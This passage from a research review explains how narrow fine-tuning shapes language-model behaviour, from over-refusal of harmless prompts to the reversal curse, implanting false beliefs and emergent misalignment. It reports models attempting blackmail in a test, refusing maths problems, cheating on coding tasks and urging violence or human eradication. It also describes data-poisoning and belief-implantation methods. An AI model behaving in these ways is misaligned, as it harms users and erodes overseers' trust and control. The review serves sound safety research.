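The first, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, unsafe answers, cheating on a coding task and choices in ethical dilemmas, so most of these traits seem to be present after SFT and to survive RL. The comparison covers only the models before and after RL, so it can't show whether RL changed a trait and later changed it back. RL could also be an indirect source of a trait if the model that wrote the SFT answers got that trait from RL. The team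 warns against assuming that other model families work the same way.

The second, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, investigates three traits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and sometimes attempts blackmail in a contrived test. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the answers.

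The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers or answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Negative emotion fell with the new prompts, whichever model wrote the answers.

Next, the team picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to cause date confusion, and swapping the two models' answers prevented it. But deleting the 734 prompts from the all-Gemini training set barely reduced the confusion. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

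The first-order rule may explain why deletion and replacement differ so much. Suppose each of the 734 Gemini answers about dates pushes the model towards date confusion by 1 unit, each of the other 9,266 Gemini answers pushes it by 0.05, and Olmo answers push equally hard the other way. With Gemini answers throughout, the total is 734 + 463 = 1,197. Deleting the date prompts leaves 463, so the trait remains. Replacing their answers with Olmo's gives −734 + 463 = −271, so the trait disappears. Using Gemini answers only on the date prompts gives 734 − 463 = 271, so the trait appears. The effect sizes are invented, and Google DeepMind didn't measure gradients, but these totals match the pattern of all the date experiments.

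The rule doesn't identify what the other 9,266 answers have in common with date confusion. Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filtering fails, and its results count against some of them:

| Possible reason | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
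| Pretraining taught the model a Gemini character, which SFT data brings back | The simplest version is unlikely, because the three traits responded differently |
| The model infers a character from the remaining answers, and that character has the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail, but may explain negative emotion |
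| Certain prompts cause the trait, whichever model answers them | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail |
| Pretraining fixed the trait | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail, because changing the answers removed them |

The case against subliminal learning is strong but not conclusive, because Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Google DeepMind also points out that students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they didn't simply copy their teachers' scores.

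A related experiment, "phantom transfer", makes the first explanation more plausible. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a teacher model with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. Researchers then remove every answer in which rules or an AI judge detect the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even if they started from a different model than the teacher. Later work found faint traces in that text that people and AI judges could often identify, so a filter can miss evidence that a careful reader can see.

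The persona selection model, which the section on narrow training discusses, is the idea that a model infers a character from its training data. It would explain why so many kinds of Gemini answer affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, ones where either model had refused a request, raised the blackmail rate even though the other answers came from Olmo's data. But a refusal might also contain a milder form of whatever leads to blackmail, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

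## How training on one topic shifts answers on that topic, and where the shift stops

One view is that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining taught. A new fact or habit should then spread along connections the base model already has, and claims that contradict those connections should be hard to implant. Another view is that fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, so it should change whatever the loss rewards, and the logical consequences of what the model learns may not follow unless the data includes them. Both views allow for topical bias, in which a narrow dataset makes its own subject, tone and answers more likely when a prompt resembles the dataset.

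### Refusing harmless requests

In 2023, many open models trained to follow instructions also followed harmful ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the mixture. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the model's answers much less harmful without lowering its scores on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" and requests for help killing weeds.

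Models also complied with some prompts they should have refused. A model trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking in, more often than a model trained to refuse instructions. The first model's refusals evidently depended on wording and grammatical form as well as harm.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how much resemblance matters. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful prompts in a safety dataset but keep everything else. For example, a request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became a request for a legal way to retrieve them. They then rewrote each harmless prompt in three steps, making it less like the original each time. The last version of the filing cabinet prompt was "Discuss how to safely obtain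 documents from an office environment."

These are the shares of harmless prompts that a Llama 3 model refused. The starting model was a version that refuses very little.

| Harmless prompt | Before training | After training on refusals and ordinary answers | After training on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
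| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Only the general request left | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Refusals became less common as the prompts became less similar to the training data, but even the vaguest prompts were refused far more often than before training. In another test, the model trained on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions refused 96% of school maths problems. These problems look nothing like requests for help with a crime, so resemblance to the harmful prompts can't fully explain the refusals.

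Xue and colleagues then replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless prompts built from the harmful ones. Refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, and refusals on Koala, a benchmark of harmless requests, fell from 57% to 21%. This is probably because ordinary instructions differ from harmful prompts in many ways besides harm. The model can then learn to refuse based on style, and may refuse a maths problem as a result. The 248 prompts differ reliably from the harmful ones only in harm. The change made the model slightly less safe, as it complied with 8% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 1.4% after training with the ordinary instructions and 86% before any safety training.

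The wording of the refusals may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that when many training answers open with the same stock refusal, the model learns to associate that opening with surface features of the prompts.

### Traces of the subject in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can affect a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same 10,000 passages of general text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

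δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

δ would contain information about the fine-tuning subject only if fine-tuning also affected prompts on other subjects. To interpret δ, the researchers found the vocabulary tokens it most strongly suggested and, separately, added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With the multiple of δ added, this model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and promoted high-growth stocks instead.

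They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the subject of the training data. They tested 33 models, which had been trained on false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game or numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. With the results and five prompts to try on each model, the agent identified the broad subject in 91% of cases and described the training in detail in 30%. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to δ identified the broad subject in 39% of cases and gave a detailed description in 1%, which suggests that many of these traces were hard to find through conversation alone.

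Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, representing cakes all the time lowers the loss on all of them. When they removed δ's direction from the activations, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text.

Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning text. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade was at most 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. The mixing also weakened the implanted facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so the effect seems specific to narrow training.

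### Facts that work in only one direction

Training on a subject can make a model bring it up in unrelated text, yet a fact may not transfer even to a question that reverses it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people, using 30 wordings of each fact that all kept the name and description in the same order. After training on sentences like "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when a question contained the description. When the training sentences had put the name first, the model never answered such questions correctly, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

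Models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, so their reasoning ability doesn't explain this failure. The more likely cause is next-token training. When trained on "A is B", the model learns to predict B after reading A, but it predicts A only from the text before it, so it isn't trained to predict A after reading B. In terms of the first-order rule, the gradients for the two directions seem to overlap very little.

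Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation more directly. Ordinary next-token training of Gemma-3 4B still gave almost 0% accuracy on reversed facts, although the training data included other facts in both directions. They then trained an instruction-tuned version on a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. For a fact of the form "A is B", the model therefore sometimes had to predict A after reading B. Accuracy on reversed facts about fictitious celebrities rose to 45%, but fell to 0% when they never hid A.

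Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in the Gemma model a linear probe couldn't distinguish such a pair from a pair of unrelated facts. (A more complicated link between them could have escaped this test.)

The reversal curse occurs in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that it appears even after pretraining on trillions of tokens, and they reduced it by also training on reversed text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama had 0% accuracy on one reversal task, while GLM, which has a different training objective, had about 80%. Pretraining and fine-tuning share this weakness, which is some evidence that they are the same kind of learning.

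### What follows from changing one fact

Knowledge editing methods calculate a small weight update intended to change a single fact. ROME, for example, makes a rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

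*SUIT* (2025) used this benchmark to compare its own editing method with an earlier one, AlphaEdit, on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects:

| What the question tests | Example after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | 100% | 100% |
| Other correct answers | Who is Prince's other sibling? | 100% | 100% |
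| Facts that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Logical consequences | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Indirect references to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% |

The way AlphaEdit works may explain the zero. It links the activations at the end of the subject's name to the new answer, but a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain Prince's name. The question about Carminowe's sibling reverses the edited fact, much like the questions in the reversal curse experiments.

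The older methods that Cohen and colleagues tested averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the six kinds of question. A lack of background knowledge doesn't explain the failures, because Cohen and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Putting the new fact in the prompt usually worked better. For LLaMA 7B and randomly chosen facts, it gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the editing method ROME.

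Edited models were less accurate on questions about an edit's logical consequences when the subject was famous, perhaps because so many other facts depend on famous subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Editing methods also do worse on questions that require more reasoning steps (*RIPPLECOT*, 2024).

### How deeply training can implant a fact

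Synthetic document fine-tuning, a broader approach than editing, trains a model on thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. Another language model writes these documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they used 40,000 synthetic documents (about 20 million tokens) and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity.

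The tests of indirect reasoning used tasks where the implanted fact mattered but the request didn't mention it. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Its tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents usually applied their implanted facts, except for the most obviously false ones. Models given the claim in the prompt often did too, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

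These results look much better than the reversal and editing results, but the tests aren't equivalent. The documents drew on a long description of each false fact that included supporting reasons and possible consequences, so some of what looks like inference may be recall. Other cases seem harder to explain as recall. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

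The researchers also challenged the models by warning them that their recent training had included something false, asking them to criticise a text containing the claim, or having another model argue against it for four turns. The models often abandoned claims given only in the prompt but mostly kept those learned from documents, again except for the most implausible. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Longer reasoning made little difference for Qwen3-32B, which rarely changed its position on a claim partway through an answer.

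*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that states each fact in the prompt while the model trains on documents that assume it. This worked better than only prompting the original model, but the model gave up the claims more easily when challenged than it did after ordinary document training. The comparison favours ordinary training, which used 10,000 documents per fact, while the combined method used 200 to 500.

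Slocum and colleagues also looked for a difference between true and implanted facts in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have treated the claim as false, since the probes might have detected other traces of the synthetic documents.

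In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted claim affects what a model learns later. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating) as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then supported this claim when asked about it directly, in related tasks and in debate.

Next, they used RL to teach the model to cheat on coding problems. In this setting, learning to cheat also causes misbehaviour elsewhere (discussed in the next section). A prompt during RL saying that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this spread, but the documents did not prevent it. Misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs with neither the documents nor the prompt.

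Document training did shape later learning when the association was new. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences. After RL taught the model to cheat, it cited consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. RL without the documents had no such effect. They suggest that the documents could add a new association but couldn't override the existing one between cheating and bad behaviour. This distinction is tentative because they tested only one model and one RL environment, and reward hacking may be an unusual concept. But the experiment shows that a model can affirm a claim in every conversational test without the claim affecting what it learns in later training.

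### What predicts how far a change spreads

An edit to one fact tends to spread to prompts with similar gradients, which aren't always the prompts with similar meanings. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients for an edited fact and for related facts. Its correlation with how well the edit spread was up to 0.85, which fits the first-order rule. Edits also spread to prompts where they produced wrong answers. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also answered "Syria" when asked to complete a sentence about where he was not a citizen. The gradients for the two sentences were very similar. The gradients for English and Chinese versions of a fact were nearly unrelated, and edits transferred poorly between the two languages.

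Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. Variety within the subject therefore helps a fact spread to relevant questions, whereas the unrelated text in Minder and colleagues' experiments mainly kept the subject from appearing in unrelated answers.

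Without precautions, models trained on synthetic documents brought up the implanted facts too often. One model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document, which gave the model a signal for when to write about the subject. They also left the tag out of the loss and mixed in ordinary web text. The models then mentioned the facts less often on distantly related questions, but still used them when they were relevant.

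**Agreement with prior knowledge.** On most measures, the probability the original model gave to the false answers on multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted the false facts. This strong effect of pretraining is what the elicitation view predicts. More varied data can partly make up for low plausibility. For one of the least plausible facts, agreement in open-ended questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents. The higher rate favours the continued-learning view, since enough new data made the model repeat a claim that contradicted what it had learned before.

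## Why narrow training can change behaviour on every topic

Harmful behaviour learned from a narrow dataset can spread to prompts that have nothing in common with the training data in subject or wording. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining taught. The harmful behaviour should then come from something the model already represents, and very different narrow datasets should bring out much the same thing. Another possibility is that fine-tuning is more of the same kind of training as pretraining. In that case, the spread should depend on which weights the narrow task shares with other behaviour, and some of it may come from the loss of earlier safety training.

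### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with prior safety training, on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

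The team's dataset had 6,000 examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The lower figure probably better predicts behaviour on an arbitrary question. When the team trained on the same code framed as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

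In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions and the judge, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

A very small update can cause the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports it after training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. It also appeared in three model families and after full fine-tuning. With the paper's new datasets, 99% of answers were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work. A rank-1 adapter can push a matrix's output along only one direction. The frozen weights must therefore be mostly responsible for turning that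 push into harmful answers on many subjects, which fits the elicitation view well.

Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

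Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. For 12 of the datasets, control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the harmful answers caused most of the change, not the prompts or the extra training.

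The two extreme scores need some caution. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the team's LoRA updates reached the attention matrices of only 16 of its 64 layers, which may have protected it.

### Training data as evidence about the speaker

One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that training data acts as evidence about who is speaking. A person who slips security flaws into someone's code is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the model uses the same representation of the speaker's character on every topic, changing that representation will change its answers on all of them.

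Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires it to predict what people, fictional characters and AI systems would write, and that post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They expect training on an example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

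Bayes' rule shows how such evidence could add up:

new odds = old odds × p(answer | malicious) / p(answer | well-meaning)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious coder is 40 times as likely as a well-meaning one to write each insecure answer. Each independent example then multiplies the odds by 40, so after three examples they are 64 to 1. If the user has asked for insecure code for a security course, both kinds of coder are equally likely to write it, and the odds don't change. This calculation is only an analogy for what training might do, because gradient descent doesn't carry it out and the experiments use thousands of examples.

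The same reasoning applies to harmless data. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they called weird generalization. They trained GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model also took on a 19th-century persona in other conversations, answering, for example, that the United States has 38 states. This persona fits the training data, because a speaker who uses those bird names probably lives in the 19th century, whereas a general pull towards harm can't explain it.

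Open-weight models show the effect much more weakly. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael got answers with the old names. At most 10% of the models' answers to Michael's general questions showed a 19th-century persona. When the team added 20,000 examples in which other users asked the same questions and got names still in use, the share for Michael rose to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, while the share for other users stayed low.

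Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When every training example is a bird question from Michael, the language model can learn to give old-fashioned answers to bird questions in general. Adding modern answers to the same questions from other people rules that out and leaves Michael as the explanation. The regression explains when the persona appears, but not why learning old bird names would also lead the language model to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

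Marks and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Wang and colleagues identified a feature in GPT-4o's activations that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening the feature made misbehaviour more common, and weakening it made misbehaviour less common. The feature was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that the model had learned it before the narrow training.

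Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain an assistant's behaviour. They also note that researchers may find features learned in pretraining easier to interpret than those learned later. If so, existing research would make the reuse of pretraining features look more common than it is.

### Side effects that add up

The accumulation account explains the broad change in behaviour without appealing to a speaker that the model imitates. Training pushes the weights in directions that help with the narrow task, some of these directions also affect unrelated answers, and the side effects add up. The first-order rule explains how these side effects arise. Even a tiny overlap between gradients can matter if it recurs, as it did in the subliminal learning experiment with digits.

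Forgetting may cause some of the side effects. Safety training comes late in a model's training, and any further training could weaken its effects. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 1.3% after training on good code, and 4.0% after training on insecure code. Training on good medical, legal or security advice raised the rate to at most 0.3%, so forgetting can't explain the much larger effects of bad advice in those fields.

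Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report a similar result with chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but training on the most upvoted ones also caused some. This is awkward for the inference account, because a popular chemistry answer is poor evidence that its writer is malicious. A defender of the account could reply that the answer does suggest an ordinary forum user, who may be less careful than an AI assistant. That reply is plausible, but it also shows how easily the account can be adjusted to fit results that seem to count against it.

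The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict for three experiments:

| Change to the training | Inference account | Accumulation account |
|---|---|---|
| Give an innocent reason for the same harmful answers | Much less spread | Little difference, because most of the text is the same |
| Stop the model from representing the speaker's character | Little or no spread | Other shared directions still carry it |
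| Divide the same amount of harmful data among more topics | More spread, because the evidence is more consistent | No extra spread, because each topic gets less data |

Betley and colleagues' security-course result supports the inference account on the first of these tests. Nadaf adds that the accounts also differ on whether narrow training and broad misbehaviour are already linked before fine-tuning begins. That difference separates the accounts less well than he suggests, because two gradients can overlap at the start even if the model doesn't represent a speaker.

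### Removing the speaker's character from the activations

Nadaf tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the differences in activations reflected the prompts' descriptions of the speaker.

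Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and medicine, and kept the four strongest directions for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, while about 0.0008 would be expected for random sets of four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. The sets were largely distinct from directions for writing style, which he extracted in the same way. The model therefore had a shared representation of something like recklessness before any harmful fine-tuning.

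During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed the subspace, the set of all combinations of these directions, from the activations at three layers:

h' = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, so UUᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies within it. Removing this part reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. In the opposite test, adding the reckless direction to the original model, without fine-tuning it, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

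This is strong evidence that, in this model, broad misalignment forms through a representation that already existed, but weaker evidence that the representation is specifically of bad characters. With the subspace removed, the model's score for giving the bad advice that fine-tuning was meant to teach also fell, from 0.90 to 0. The removal may therefore have taken away the ability to play any bad character, or something more general still. The random subspace was also an imperfect control, because it probably carried less of the model's activity.

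Removing the subspace only after training, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways to express the behaviour, or the removal was less effective at that stage. All these results come from a single instruction-tuned model, so they can't show whether the representation came from pretraining or post-training.

Nadaf's test of the first prediction gave much less support to the inference account. He calculated whether the first training step would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to aligned ones. Insecure code had a larger effect in this direction than the same code with an educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. The update from an ordinary chat dataset pointed more closely in this direction than the update from insecure code did. Most of the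 initial effect therefore had nothing to do with bad intent, as one would expect from accumulation.

After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. If anything, this is the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, where insecure code led to more misalignment than the educational version. The rates are low and the model is smaller than GPT-4o, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. But the best-known evidence for the inference account wasn't reproduced in the model that provides the account's strongest experimental support.

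The third test was inconclusive. Nadaf divided about 230,000 tokens of harmful data among four subjects and measured how much the probability of misaligned answers rose. It rose more than when he added together the updates from four separate training runs, as the inference account predicts. But when he also counted the change in the probability of aligned answers, the difference reversed sign. Judged answers were also inconclusive. The misaligned share was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance, and one pair of subjects reached 41.0%. A harmless mixture of the same size and variety gave 1.0%, so variety alone doesn't cause misalignment.

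### Whether different datasets bring out the same thing

If the inference account is right, bad medical advice and risky financial advice should change a model in similar ways, since both suggest a reckless or malicious speaker. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and gather information from earlier tokens in different ways. For each version, Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 heads by how far they moved the activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions.

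They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. The five selected heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine prompts and much of the misalignment from medical advice remained. The overlap between versions is weaker evidence for a shared representation of the speaker. All three versions started from the same weights and were trained on similar kinds of bad advice, so their gradients would probably have favoured some of the same heads even without such a representation.

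Evidence about what the shared features represent supports the inference account more clearly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment With Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. When individual features were strengthened in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them almost to normal.

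Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining dataset for text linked to these features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This doesn't prove that such stories created the features. Proving that would require pretraining a model without the stories. Marks and colleagues cite a related 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, and the finished assistant behaved worse.

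The benchmark results show that models fine-tuned on harmful datasets can differ in which harmful behaviours they develop, which doesn't fit a simple version of the persona idea in which every such dataset activates the same harmful character. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Averaged across models, fine-tuning on insecure code caused no misaligned answers to the eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. The persona selection model can accommodate these differences because it allows for many characters, but it didn't predict which dataset would produce which behaviour.

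Training data that shows a character more openly changes behaviour more. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil character. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B became much more misaligned after training on these answers than after training on incorrect ones. Training on the evil answers also left scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU almost unchanged, while training on incorrect advice lowered them.

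Su and colleagues conclude that character matters more than wrong content. Their MMLU result shows that misalignment needn't come from a loss of ability. Their comparison between datasets is less fair, because the evil answers were openly malicious while the incorrect ones were often just wrong. They also counted only clear malice or support for illegal or unethical acts as misalignment, which may be why incorrect advice scored near zero in their study but caused considerable misalignment in others.

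### Why the general change is easier to learn

Giving bad advice about everything is a simpler rule than giving bad advice only about medicine, which requires the model to recognise medical questions and change its behaviour for them. Training on medical questions alone doesn't penalise the simpler rule, because the data contains no other questions on which it would fail.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned if the loss includes a KL penalty. But the general solution, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned, reached a lower training loss, was more robust to perturbation, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. According to Kaczér and colleagues, who summarise this work, the general solution also needs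 a smaller weight change, and a little training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread again.

These findings help to explain why such different datasets produce the same kind of behaviour. If pretraining has already given the model an efficient way to produce bad answers of every kind, gradient descent will tend to use it. The findings support the elicitation view more firmly than they support the persona selection model, because the efficient direction may not represent a character. It could be any direction that affects harmful answers on many subjects at once.

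Zhang and colleagues looked for an easier way to reach a narrow solution by changing how the step size varied during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, but none produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved much better on other topics. Across most of their models and datasets, lower training loss went with more misalignment in general.

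They also found that the original model partly determines which questions are affected. Its activations on each question, measured before the harmful fine-tuning, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores. The fine-tuned model's scores on individual questions also had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the base model, which had no post-training. Some of the misalignment may therefore be a partial return to the base model's behaviour, although this correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

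Fine-tuning moved the activations for training questions and test questions in similar directions, and the directions were more similar where the activations had already overlapped before fine-tuning. The first-order rule predicts this without assuming that the model infers anything about the speaker. But a representation of the speaker shared across prompts would also make their activations overlap, so the two explanations may partly describe the same process at different levels of detail.

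### Keeping the change narrow

Methods for preventing emergent misalignment give further evidence about its causes, because each blocks a different part of the process. Kaczér and colleagues compared several of them on Qwen2.5-7B. A good method would let the model learn bad medical or legal advice, which stands in for any unusual task a customer might want to teach, without changing its other answers. These are the shares of misaligned answers for two of their four harmful datasets:

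| Method | Trained on bad medical advice: general questions | Medical questions | Trained on bad legal advice: general questions | Legal questions |
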